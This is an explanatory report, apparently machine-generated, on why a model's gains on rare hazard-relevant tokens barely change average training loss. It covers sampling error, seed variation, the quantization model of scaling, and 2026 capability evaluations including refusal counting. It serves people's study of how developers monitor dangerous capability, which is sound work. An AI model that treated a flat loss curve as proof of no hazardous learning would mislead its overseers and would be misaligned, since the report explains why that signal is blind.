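# Why hazard-relevant tokens barely move average language-modelling loss

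## Average loss and the tokens that carry hazardous knowledge

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the units of text the model processes, usually words or parts of words. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the tokens that actually follow get higher probabilities. They also hold some text back and periodically measure how badly the model predicts it, averaged over all the tokens. This average loss is the standard measure of whether training is going well.

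Some of what a model learns from its training text could help someone do serious harm, for instance with a pathogen or against a computer network. The average loss is already tracked during training, but it is usually a poor guide for overseers who want to know when the model acquires such knowledge. Tokens whose prediction draws on hazardous knowledge are so rare in ordinary text that a model can become good at predicting them while the average hardly changes. Dilution is this shrinking of a gain on a few tokens when it is averaged over all of them. Its strength depends on what one averages over and which tokens one counts as hazardous.

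### Scoring a sentence token by token

The per-token loss is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats. The loss is 0 when p = 1, 0.69 nats when p = 0.5 and 4.61 nats when p = 0.01. How the model divided the remaining probability among other tokens doesn't affect the loss.

In this example, each word and the full stop in "The capital of Australia is Canberra." counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented for illustration.

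| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| capital | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Australia | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 15.60 nats. The average loss over N tokens is

average loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all the tokens before it)

which comes here to 15.60 / 7, or 2.23 nats per token.

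Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, in this case e^2.23, or about 9.3. A model that spread its probability evenly over nine candidates at every step would have a perplexity of 9, so people sometimes use the figure as a rough intuition for how many options the model was choosing between. It doesn't describe the individual steps in the sentence above, where the model gave "of" a very high probability and "capital" a very low one.

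Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the raw text in bytes, rather than by the number of tokens. The 15.60 nats are 22.5 bits (dividing by ln 2) and the sentence occupies 37 bytes, which gives 0.61 bits per byte. This measure is useful for comparing models that split text into tokens differently, since the number of bytes stays the same. For one model family and one text, all three figures rise and fall together.

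The losses in the table suggest a problem with averaging. The two tokens with the highest loss are "capital" and "Australia", and no amount of training would make their losses low, because nothing before them determines what the sentence will be about. Knowledge of geography affects only the loss on "Canberra". A model that wrongly predicted Sydney as the capital might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.05, which would raise the loss on that token from 0.51 to 3.00 nats and leave the other six rows unchanged.

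### Why anyone would watch the average for danger

Average loss is a practical measure because computing it takes one pass over the text and requires no experts to write questions or grade answers. Developers can compute it for every saved copy of a model from the first hours of training onward. It also changes smoothly. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss on that token drops by 2.3 nats, while the score on a test that marks answers right or wrong may not change.

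Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether removing medical text from the training data leaves a model ignorant of medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The smaller models were too weak for medical exam questions to give any signal, even when nothing had been removed from their training data. Loss on medical text did distinguish these models, so they used it as the proxy for capability.

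Their medical text, however, was a set of PubMed articles from which they had removed non-medical documents and then unrelated tokens. Loss on text filtered this carefully differs from loss on a general mix of web pages, so success with it does not carry over to the general average.

### How developers judged hazardous capability in 2026

The leading developers relied on targeted tests. OpenAI sorts models by thresholds, and its highest is Critical, followed by High. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 17 November, has separate sections on the evaluations behind the High and Critical judgements in biology, and others on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the verdict that both models in the release met the High threshold in biology and chemistry and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

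Some of the more exploratory biosecurity tests in the GPT-6.2 system card are far removed from next-token prediction on ordinary text. Turner (2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. In another test, by Sequitur Research, the model worked through a simulated laboratory task on three benign organisms.

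OpenAI still tests its models for hazardous knowledge. *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology organisations, and lists a test of biorisk knowledge beside others on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. The scores appear in a Spanish-language press account, Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% of the biorisk questions right and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%, taking the most frequent of 32 answers and giving no credit for refusals. The two have the same weights, because OpenAI did no further training and changed only what the model would answer and who could use it. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Identical weights give identical loss on any text, so average loss could not have distinguished the two products. To allow for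 ability that safety training may hide, OpenAI also counted every GPT-Rosalind-6 refusal as a correct answer, which gave a score of 85.0%, above the 80% it treats as indicative of High capability.

Anthropic defines its thresholds by what a person could do with the model's help. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes results from a trial with teams of experts that formed part of the evidence on the later Mythos 5.2. Of 16 participants working on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.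 No report in the exercise to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Such tests are slow and come late. The outside evaluator SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A number that could be used as even a rough warning months earlier, without extra work, would be useful.

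### Three sets of tokens under one name

People who count "hazard-relevant tokens" may mean any of three sets, which differ greatly in size.

The broadest count includes every token in every document on a hazardous subject. Filters that keep or discard whole documents work at this level. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed text about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). They used a language model to list key terms, then flagged every document containing at least two. This flagged 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a later phase that had more specialised text. In the later phase, a second program reviewed the content of the flagged documents, which nearly halved the share to 4.96%. They chose to over-filter, so these figures don't estimate how much text is dangerous.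 They are also shares of documents rather than tokens, and most tokens in a flagged document are ordinary articles, prepositions and dates.

A stricter count keeps only the tokens that express knowledge of the subject. Rathi and Radford labelled medical text this way using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that all three words in "insert the catheter" would count. Context also matters, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. One of their sample documents is an article on hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella in passing. Token labels can pick out that clause, whereas a document filter has to keep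 or discard the whole article.

Even these labels are a proxy for what Rathi and Radford ultimately wanted to remove, which was any training text that makes a model more capable in medicine. They point out that some text may do so without containing any medical knowledge. That problem concerns a token's effect during training and is separate from dilution, which concerns the tokens used to measure loss afterwards.

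The smallest set contains only the decisive tokens, which a reader can predict well only with the relevant knowledge. Suppose a health leaflet contains the sentence "At her visit on Tuesday the doctor explained that beriberi comes from a lack of thiamine." It has 17 tokens, again taking each word as one token and counting the full stop. By the document count, all 17 are medical because the leaflet is about medicine. The medical knowledge is in the phrase "beriberi comes from a lack of thiamine", which has 7 tokens. To find the decisive tokens, we have to compare two readers, again using invented probabilities.

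| Token | Probability, reader who knows the disease | Probability, reader who does not | Extra loss for the second reader, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| beriberi | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| comes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| from | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| lack | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| thiamine | 0.50 | 0.002 | 5.52 |

"Thiamine" is clearly decisive. "Lack" is marginal, because a reader who knows that beriberi is a deficiency disease expects the word, while one who doesn't might as easily expect a virus or a parasite. The count is therefore one or two, down from 17, depending on whether "lack" is included. A search for technical vocabulary would pick out the wrong token, because "beriberi" is the most specialised word in the sentence but is not decisive. Both readers have a loss of 7.6 nats on it, since neither could have guessed which disease the doctor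 would bring up.

The hazard share, f, is the fraction of tokens in an evaluation text that are hazard-relevant. A value of f means little unless we know which tokens were counted. In this one sentence, f is 100%, 41%, or between 6% and 12%, depending on the set counted. A general evaluation text contains few such sentences.

### WMDP and the use of proxies

Nobody can responsibly publish a list of the decisive tokens for making a weapon, so open research uses substitutes. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The set has 4,157 questions in one version of the paper and 3,668 in the 2024 conference version. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, starting from accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and at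 least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. Green is general science that a model ought to keep, such as what mitochondria do. Red is directly dangerous information, and they removed anything sensitive or under export control from the question set. The questions test yellow knowledge, which falls between the two and is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the red. They serve as a proxy for red knowledge on the assumption that a model without the yellow knowledge will lack most of the red as well.

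According to the WMDP paper, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it has learned into a working sequence of steps, and multiple-choice questions have weaknesses of their own. WMDP is useful for studying loss because each question leads up to one answer and blind guessing gets only a quarter of the answers right, so the test consists almost entirely of points where knowledge matters, which are rare in general text.

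Researchers still use WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on making trained models forget chosen subjects, reports WMDP scores for Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, both small by that year's standards. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions to define what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, and trained their own 6.9-billion-parameter models only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on those questions.

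Researchers use proxies partly because of secrecy and partly because of model size. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous capability, so they chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. Medical text is plentiful, licensing exams provide ready-made tests, and anyone may read the examples. But the abundance of medical text is a drawback for studying dilution. Detailed weapons knowledge is presumably much less common on the web, so a gain in medicine should be easier to see in average loss than an equal gain in a hazardous subject.

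## How averaging shrinks a large gain on rare tokens

How much harder the rarer subject is to see follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer measures an earlier and a later version of a model on the same evaluation text of N tokens. With a hazard share of f, the text contains fN hazard-relevant tokens and (1 − f)N others. Adding up the losses of both groups and dividing by N gives

average loss = f × (mean loss on hazard-relevant tokens) + (1 − f) × (mean loss on the rest)

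Both versions read the same text, so f is the same for both. Subtracting the earlier average from the later one gives

change in average loss = f × (change on hazard-relevant tokens) + (1 − f) × (change on the rest)

A negative change is an improvement. The equation is exact, and it holds however one sorts the tokens into two groups.

Better prediction of hazard-relevant tokens can lower the average loss by at most f times their earlier mean loss, where f is their share of all tokens. This limit exists because a per-token loss can't go below zero. If the mean loss on these tokens was 4.6 nats, perfect prediction would lower the average by f × 4.6 nats.

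Learning to predict a very rare token perfectly barely lowers the average loss, even for a model that starts by giving every token equal probability. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026), a report from a European project to build open language models, describes models trained with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Equal probabilities over that vocabulary give a loss of 10.8 nats per token. Going from there to perfect prediction on one token in a million would lower the average by 0.000011 nats. The loss on a token can exceed 10.8 nats if a model gives the correct token a very low probability, but a single loss of 20 nats still adds only 0.00002 nats to the average of a million-token text.

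Counting more tokens as hazard-relevant raises f but doesn't weaken the dilution, as the sentence about beriberi shows. Over its 17 tokens, the reader who knew the disease had 7.31 nats less loss than the reader who didn't, or 0.43 nats less per token. If all 17 tokens count, f is 100% and the mean gain is 0.43 nats. If only the seven tokens of the medical phrase count, f is 41% and the mean gain is 1.04 nats. If only "lack" and "thiamine" count, f is 12% and the mean gain is 3.66 nats. The product of f and the mean gain is 0.43 nats in all three cases, because the additional tokens add nothing to the total gain and only lower the mean.

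The ceiling, however, depends on which tokens are counted. It is 0.54 nats for the two decisive tokens and 1.30 nats for the whole phrase, because the phrase includes the 7.6 nats on "beriberi" that neither reader could have avoided. Counting only the decisive tokens therefore gives the more informative ceiling.

### One token in a million

As an invented example, let f be one in a million, and suppose the model's probability for each of these tokens rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on each such token falls from 4.61 to 0.11 nats, a gain of 4.5 nats out of a possible 4.61. This is a large change in knowledge, but if nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only 0.000001 × 4.5, or 0.0000045 nats.

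If the average loss was 2 nats before, perplexity falls from 7.389056 to 7.389023. A developer who reports two decimals would print 7.39 both times. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), a paper on keeping some of a model's capabilities private, reports losses to five decimals, but the fall in loss would be less than half a unit in the fifth decimal place. On public-domain text, its model with 180 million parameters has a loss of 3.13161, and its model with 650 million has a loss of 2.79283. The paper describes the larger model as substantially more capable and warns against dismissing the gap of 0.34 nats as modest. That gap is about 75,000 times the fall in the example.

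The fall in average loss in the example can also be expressed as additional training compute. Over a limited range, average loss falls by a roughly constant amount with each e-fold increase in compute (a factor of e, about 2.72). If that amount is 0.025 nats, the example's fall of 0.0000045 nats corresponds to 0.0000045 / 0.025 = 0.00018 e-folds, or about 0.018% more compute. In a 90-day training run at constant speed, that would be an extra 23 minutes.

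The 0.025 is a round figure, but published formulas for loss give slopes of a similar order. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted one to experiments with over 400 models, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the fit. The corrected formula has a floor of 1.8172 nats, plus one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the training text grows. If the developer splits compute optimally between the two, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power of −0.178. At an average loss of 2 nats, the loss above the floor is 0.183 nats, so the slope is 0.178 × 0.183, or 0.033 nats per e-fold of compute. The equivalent formula from Ajroldi and colleagues has a floor of 1.030 nats and an exponent of −0.084, which gives 0.081 nats per e-fold at the same average loss.

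With those slopes, the gain in the example equals the gain from 0.014% more compute under one formula and 0.006% more under the other. The formulas give different results partly because the models behind them were trained on different text, and a loss of 2 nats on one text doesn't represent the same skill as a loss of 2 nats on another.

The slope also flattens as the loss approaches the floor, so a given fall in loss takes more compute. According to the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, reaching 1.85 nats takes about 15,000 times as much compute as reaching 2. Even at 1.85 nats, the same gain would equal only 0.08% more compute, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

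All these figures assume that predictions of the other tokens stay exactly the same, which they don't in practice. If a typical probability for those tokens slipped from 0.5 to 0.49999775, their loss would rise by 0.0000045 nats, enough to cancel the gain. During most of training, the loss on those tokens falls by much more than this, so the newly acquired knowledge would account for only a tiny part of a drop the developer already expected.

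### When the share is one in a hundred

The drop in average loss is proportional to the hazard share, f. The table varies only f, holding the gain at 4.5 nats, the starting loss at 2 nats and the slope at 0.025 nats per e-fold.

| Hazard share | Fall in average loss, in nats | Perplexity afterwards (7.389 before) | Extra compute for the same fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000045 | 7.389 | 0.018% |
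| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000045 | 7.389 | 0.18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00045 | 7.386 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045 | 7.356 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.045 | 7.064 | 505% |

At a share of 1%, the gain lowers the average loss by 0.045 nats. To get the same reduction through ordinary scaling, the developer would need about six times as much compute. The formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives 4.9 times and the one from Ajroldi and colleagues gives 1.8 times, but on any of these estimates the reduction would be noticeable on a loss curve. The share would have to be about 7.5% for the gain to match the gap of 0.34 nats between the models with 180 million and 650 million parameters.

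Decisive tokens are unlikely to make up as much as 1% of general web text, but the developer chooses the evaluation text. If specialist papers made up a fifth of that text, and one in 20 of their tokens were decisive, f would be 1%. The average loss of the same model, with the same knowledge, would then fall 10,000 times as much as in the one-in-a-million case.

### Sampling error

An average over a text is exact for that text, but the developer usually wants to know about the kind of text it represents, and another sample would have given a slightly different average. The standard error measures how much a mean typically varies between samples. For n independent items, it is their standard deviation divided by the square root of n.

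Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to compare two language models statistically. He discusses test questions, but the formulas work equally well for tokens. He advises analysing the difference between the models on each item rather than comparing their separate averages. Models tend to agree about which items are hard, and this shared variation cancels out in the paired differences.

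Pairing, which compares two models on the same tokens, helps a great deal because losses vary so much from token to token. The seven losses in the sentence about Canberra have a standard deviation of 2.4 nats. If two models' losses each had that spread and we measured the models on separate samples, the difference between a token's loss in one sample and a token's loss in the other would have a standard deviation of 3.4 nats. Pairing might reduce this to 0.5 nats, though that is an optimistic assumption because it requires the two models' losses to have a correlation of about 0.98.

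With 10 million independent tokens, the standard error is 0.5 / √10,000,000, or 0.00016 nats, which is about 35 times the effect in the example. About ten of those tokens are hazard-relevant, and together they contribute a gain of 45 nats, while the small random differences on all the other tokens typically add up to around 1,580 nats in either direction.

A common rule is to take a difference seriously once it reaches two standard errors. Here that requires (2 × 0.5 / 0.0000045)² tokens, or about 50 billion. That is 59 times the 0.838 billion held-out tokens on which Ajroldi and colleagues measured loss, and 45 times the 1.1 billion in *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of how to lower the learning rate during training. It is also a sixth of the 300 billion tokens that Ajroldi and colleagues used for their longest training runs.

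Fifty billion tokens would still give the developer only an even chance of detecting the gain, because the true effect would lie exactly on the threshold and noise would push the measured difference below it about half the time. The developer would need about 100 billion tokens of evaluation text for a four in five chance.

The number of tokens required is proportional to 1/f², so it drops quickly as f increases. With the same standard deviation, about 5 million tokens are enough when f is one in 10,000, and about 500 when f is 1%.

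A small evaluation text may not contain any of the relevant tokens. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being relevant, a text of a million tokens contains one on average, but the probability that it contains none is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If the text contains none and the other predictions stay the same, the two versions of the model have identical losses.

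Real tokens are not independent, because they come in documents. If the later model is slightly worse at legal prose, it will be slightly worse on thousands of neighbouring tokens in the same contract, and those tokens provide much less evidence than the same number scattered over many documents. Miller handles this by treating related items as a cluster. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, clustering by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large. On two other tests the factors were 1.10 and 1.88.

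In long documents, even a weak correlation between tokens can greatly increase the variance. If documents are 1,000 tokens long and the differences on any two tokens in a document have a correlation of 0.01, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The required sample then grows from 50 billion tokens to more than 540 billion.

Figures from Ajroldi and colleagues suggest that such clustering is considerable in ordinary text. They evaluated 204,800 sequences of roughly 4,100 tokens and calculated the standard error from the spread between sequences. For a model with 50 million parameters, it was 0.00063 nats. If the token losses had been independent, with a standard deviation of 3 nats, it would have been about 0.0001 nats, a sixth as large. These figures are for a single model's loss. Pairing two models' losses on the same text would remove some of the clustering, since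 a difficult document is difficult for both models.

Hazard-relevant tokens are likely to come in clusters. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures loss across many kinds of text, samples whole documents, as most evaluation texts do. In its tests, the variance of perplexity falls steadily as the sample grows, so more text helps. But if hazard-relevant tokens occur ten to a document, a share of one in a million means only one relevant document in every 10 million tokens. The chance that a million-token text has none is then about 90%, compared with 37% if the tokens were scattered independently.

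In the sample of 10 million tokens, the ten hazard-relevant tokens show a total gain of 45 nats. If we scored only those ten, their total loss would vary randomly by about 1.6 nats, or 6.3 nats if their losses vary four times as much as those of other tokens. The gain would be obvious in either case. Averaging over the whole sample hides the gain by including noise from the 9,999,990 irrelevant tokens.

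### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting weights and the random order of its documents. Runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different average losses, and using more evaluation text doesn't reduce these differences.

This matters to someone who wants to attribute the difference between two finished models to a cause, such as a batch of virology papers that only one of them trained on, but not to someone who only wants to know which model predicts a text better. Following a single run over time avoids comparing seeds, but the loss also fluctuates from one saved copy of the model to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in model evaluation, separately measures this fluctuation and the effects of the initial weights and the document order.

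Ajroldi and colleagues trained their 50-million-parameter model five times on 6 billion tokens, changing only the seed. After subtracting the sampling error, they found that the losses had a standard deviation of 0.00267 nats, nearly 600 times the effect in the example. With less suitable training settings, the standard deviation was up to three times larger. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. Changing only the initial weights gave 0.0076 nats and changing only the data order gave 0.0072, so either source of randomness alone produces most of the variation.

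*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) treats a difference in overall validation loss as larger than run-to-run variation only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs with different seeds. With the standard deviation across seeds from Ajroldi and colleagues, this threshold would be 2 × √2 × 0.00267, or 0.0076 nats. A gain of 4.5 nats on hazard-relevant tokens would reach it only if they made up at least 0.17% of all tokens, or about one in 600. With the figure from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they would have to make up about one in 200.

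Averaging over many runs would reduce this variation in principle, but the developer would have to train about 2.8 million models with the virology papers and another 2.8 million without them to detect a difference of 0.0000045 nats against a standard deviation of 0.00267.

Loss may vary less between runs when models are larger and trained for longer. *Straight to Zero* found "remarkably low" variation over five runs at 111 million parameters, except where high learning rates made training unstable. But variation low enough for choosing a learning rate can still be hundreds of times too high for detecting a gain on rare tokens in the average loss. The best figures come from small models because, as *Signal and Noise* points out, repeating a very large training run just to measure its variation is too expensive.

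Models trained with different seeds also make different predictions for individual tokens. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far apart their probabilities were at each token. The models came to agree sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens and on function words such as "of" than on infrequent tokens and content words. Many hazard-relevant tokens are presumably rare technical terms. If so, chance affects them more than most tokens, and a difference between two models on a handful of them may be due to the seed alone.

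### What an exact average leaves open

Suppose the developer could remove all this noise and knew that the average loss over a million tokens had fallen by exactly 0.0000045 nats. The total loss would have fallen by 4.5 nats, but many different changes could have produced that fall.

| Number of tokens that improved | Gain on each, in nats | Example of such a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1% to 90% |
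| 10 | 0.45 | 50% to 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 50% to 50.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000045 | 50% to 50.0002% |

The first row could describe either a model that has learned one dangerous fact or one that has learned the result of a football match. The last row describes a model that is imperceptibly better at everything. These cases can't be distinguished from the average alone, because it gives one equation for a million unknown per-token changes in loss.

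Changes in loss on different tokens can also cancel out. If loss falls by 4.5 nats on the name of a reagent and rises by 4.5 nats on the surname of a minor politician, the average stays the same. An unchanged average therefore doesn't show that the model has learned nothing.

If loss on the rest of the text didn't get worse, the mean gain on hazard-relevant tokens is at most the fall in average loss divided by f, the fraction of tokens that are hazard-relevant. If the average has fallen by 0.001 nats and f is 1%, the gain is at most 0.1 nats, which rules out any dramatic learning. If f is one in a million, the same fall gives a limit of 1,000 nats, which is too high to rule anything out.

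*SuperBPE* (2025) compares two 8-billion-parameter models with nearly equal average losses but very different distributions of loss across tokens. One model splits text with byte-pair encoding, the common method, and the other uses a variant whose tokens can span several words. The variant model's average loss in bits per byte was slightly worse, but it did better on a wide range of tasks. It had fewer tokens with very low loss and far fewer with very high loss. The paper suggests that the drop in very-high-loss tokens may explain the task results, because the tokens that decide a task score tend to be among the hardest to predict. The two models don't share the same tokens, so their losses can't be compared token by token, and this explanation remains plausible but undemonstrated.

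The same problem arises with whole groups of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) point out that aggregate test sets give clean trends because they average over very different kinds of text, which conceals how unevenly models perform on them. They trained 255 models and tracked the performance gaps between kinds of text as compute increased.

One could also keep a single number but weight the tokens differently. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) observes that ordinary validation loss treats all tokens equally, so it is only a rough guide to performance on tasks. It proposes weighting each token by how much it matters for the capability in question. In the one-in-a-million example, weighting hazard-relevant tokens 10,000 times as heavily as others would raise their share of the total weight to about 1%. But someone must already know which tokens are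 hazard-relevant to assign these weights.

### Gwern and nostalgebraist on small differences in loss

Two bloggers described the main idea informally in 2020 and 2021. They were writing about whether larger language models would become generally intelligent, not about hazardous knowledge.

The writer Gwern published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3. The essay describes a model learning letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together during training, with each stage lowering the loss by less than the one before. In one example, a woman called Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that hasn't learned gendered pronouns and guesses between "he" and "she" at random incurs one extra bit of loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, in line with Gwern's "barely <0.02".

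Any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it hardly affects the average loss. Gwern argues that subtler errors affect it even less. When a text says that someone is alive and ten sentences later calls them dead, or has a person do something physically improbable, he estimates that the error adds less than ten-thousandths of a bit per character. The gain in the one-in-a-million example is smaller still, at 0.0000016 bits per character if a token averages four characters, or about a sixtieth of one ten-thousandth.

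Gwern concludes from this that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the final small reductions in loss require the most of what people think of as intelligence. He compares them with decisions in a human life, where nearly everyone handles everyday actions equally well. People differ mainly in rare choices, where one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. A small average improvement may be very important if it improves those choices.

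The essay also presents GPT-3 as evidence of how much a fall in loss can improve a model's abilities, but it mixes units. It reports that the loss fell by about half, from 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, so it is in bits, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that OpenAI fitted in nats. In nats, the loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or by about a quarter. If anything, the correction strengthens his case, since a smaller reduction came with the same new abilities. He says he doesn't know what a further reduction would bring.

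A 2021 post by nostalgebraist, *larger language models may disappoint you*, makes the connection with sampling error. He accepted that loss would keep falling and that a model with a perfect grasp of text would have most human abilities, but he doubted that the abilities would arrive quickly enough to matter. He imagined most of them "locked away in the very last tiny sliver of loss" above the true randomness of text, a sliver so small that it could be distinguished from data-sampling noise only with vastly larger validation sets.

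He offered this as a hypothetical variant of a scenario, without calculating it or claiming it was true. His broader forecast that larger models would add no fundamentally new strengths has not held up, and by the time he published the draft he no longer endorsed everything in it. The statistical point doesn't depend on that forecast, and the requirement of 50 billion tokens quantifies it. The small loss he described was the last fraction that a nearly perfect model still had to remove. The gain on hazard-relevant tokens is just as hard to see, but it can come at any stage of training, even when the average loss is still far above its floor and falling quickly for other reasons.

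## Why rare knowledge adds so little to the loss curve

Average loss falls smoothly as language models grow, even though a model may acquire a particular ability quite suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for both. It also suggests why so much of what a capable model has left to learn is rare, which was an assumption in the one-in-a-million example.

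"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" conjectures that predicting text takes a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, such as a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. It calls these pieces quanta, by analogy with Planck's quanta of energy, because a network has either learned a given piece or it hasn't. Some pieces help on far more tokens than others, and a well-trained network learns them in order, from the most widely useful to the least. A larger network, or one trained on more text, gets further down this list. The paper also assumes that usefulness follows a power law, so the fraction of tokens on which a piece helps is inversely proportional to a fixed power of its position on the list.

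### From separate pieces to a smooth curve

Number the pieces from the most to the least widely useful, and let p_k be the fraction of tokens on which piece k helps. The power law is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the infinite sum 1 + 2^−(α+1) + 3^−(α+1) + …, which makes the fractions add up to 1. In the simplest version, every token depends on exactly one piece. The loss on a token is b nats if the network lacks that piece and a nats if it has learned it. Once the network has learned the first n pieces,

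average loss = a × (p_1 + … + p_n) + b × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

This is the weighted sum from before, with tokens sorted by whether the network has the piece they depend on. Since the fractions add up to 1, it simplifies to

average loss = a + (b − a) × (fraction of tokens whose piece is still missing)

For large n, approximating the sum with an integral gives a missing fraction of about n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1)). The loss above the floor a is therefore roughly proportional to n^−α, so the curve looks smooth even though it consists entirely of separate drops.

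Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in a family of language models. The table uses that value for α and the earlier example's assumption that learning any piece lowers the loss by 4.5 nats on each token where it helps.

| Position of the piece on the list | Tokens per million on which it helps | Fall in average loss when the network learns it, in nats | Tokens whose piece is still missing afterwards |
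|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 79,000 | 0.36 | 92% |
| 100th | 540 | 0.0024 | 65% |
| 10,000th | 3.7 | 0.00002 | 44% |
| 1,000,000th | 0.025 | 0.0000001 | 30% |

The one-in-a-million example would be roughly the 33,000th piece. Going from 10,000 pieces to 20,000 lowers the average loss by 0.11 nats. A developer would easily see that change, but it is the sum of 10,000 separate drops, none larger than 0.00002 nats.

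Rare pieces together still account for a lot of loss. After the network has learned the first 10,000 pieces, the average loss is about 2 nats above its floor, and pieces further down the list account for all of that gap. Halving the gap would take about 4,200 times as many pieces. At this stage the network is learning almost only rare knowledge, but a developer can't tell from the curve which rare pieces it has learned.

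The table assumes the same gain per token for every piece, but a network might plausibly gain more on the rare ones. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues consider a network that starts by giving each answer a probability equal to its overall frequency and ends by predicting it perfectly. The gain on the 10,000th piece is then 12.5 nats per token rather than 4.5, and learning that piece lowers the average loss by 0.00005 nats. The loss curve remains close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction.

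If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, the number of pieces a network can learn is proportional to its size, and the loss above the floor is proportional to size^−α. The amount of training text also limits what a network learns. If it needs some minimum number of examples to learn a piece, a network trained on D tokens gets to a position on the list proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

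### Five hundred parity tasks

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and its position specifies the subtask. The answer is the parity (whether the sum is odd or even) of three of the other 100 bits, and each subtask has its own randomly chosen three.

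In one experiment, researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer on 500 subtasks that varied in frequency. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped sharply, at different times for different subtasks. Averaged over all 500, the loss fell smoothly and roughly as a power law. Mastering any subtask takes a network from guessing, which has a loss of 0.69 nats, to near certainty. This lowers the average loss by 0.24 nats for the most common subtask but by only 0.00004 nats for the rarest.

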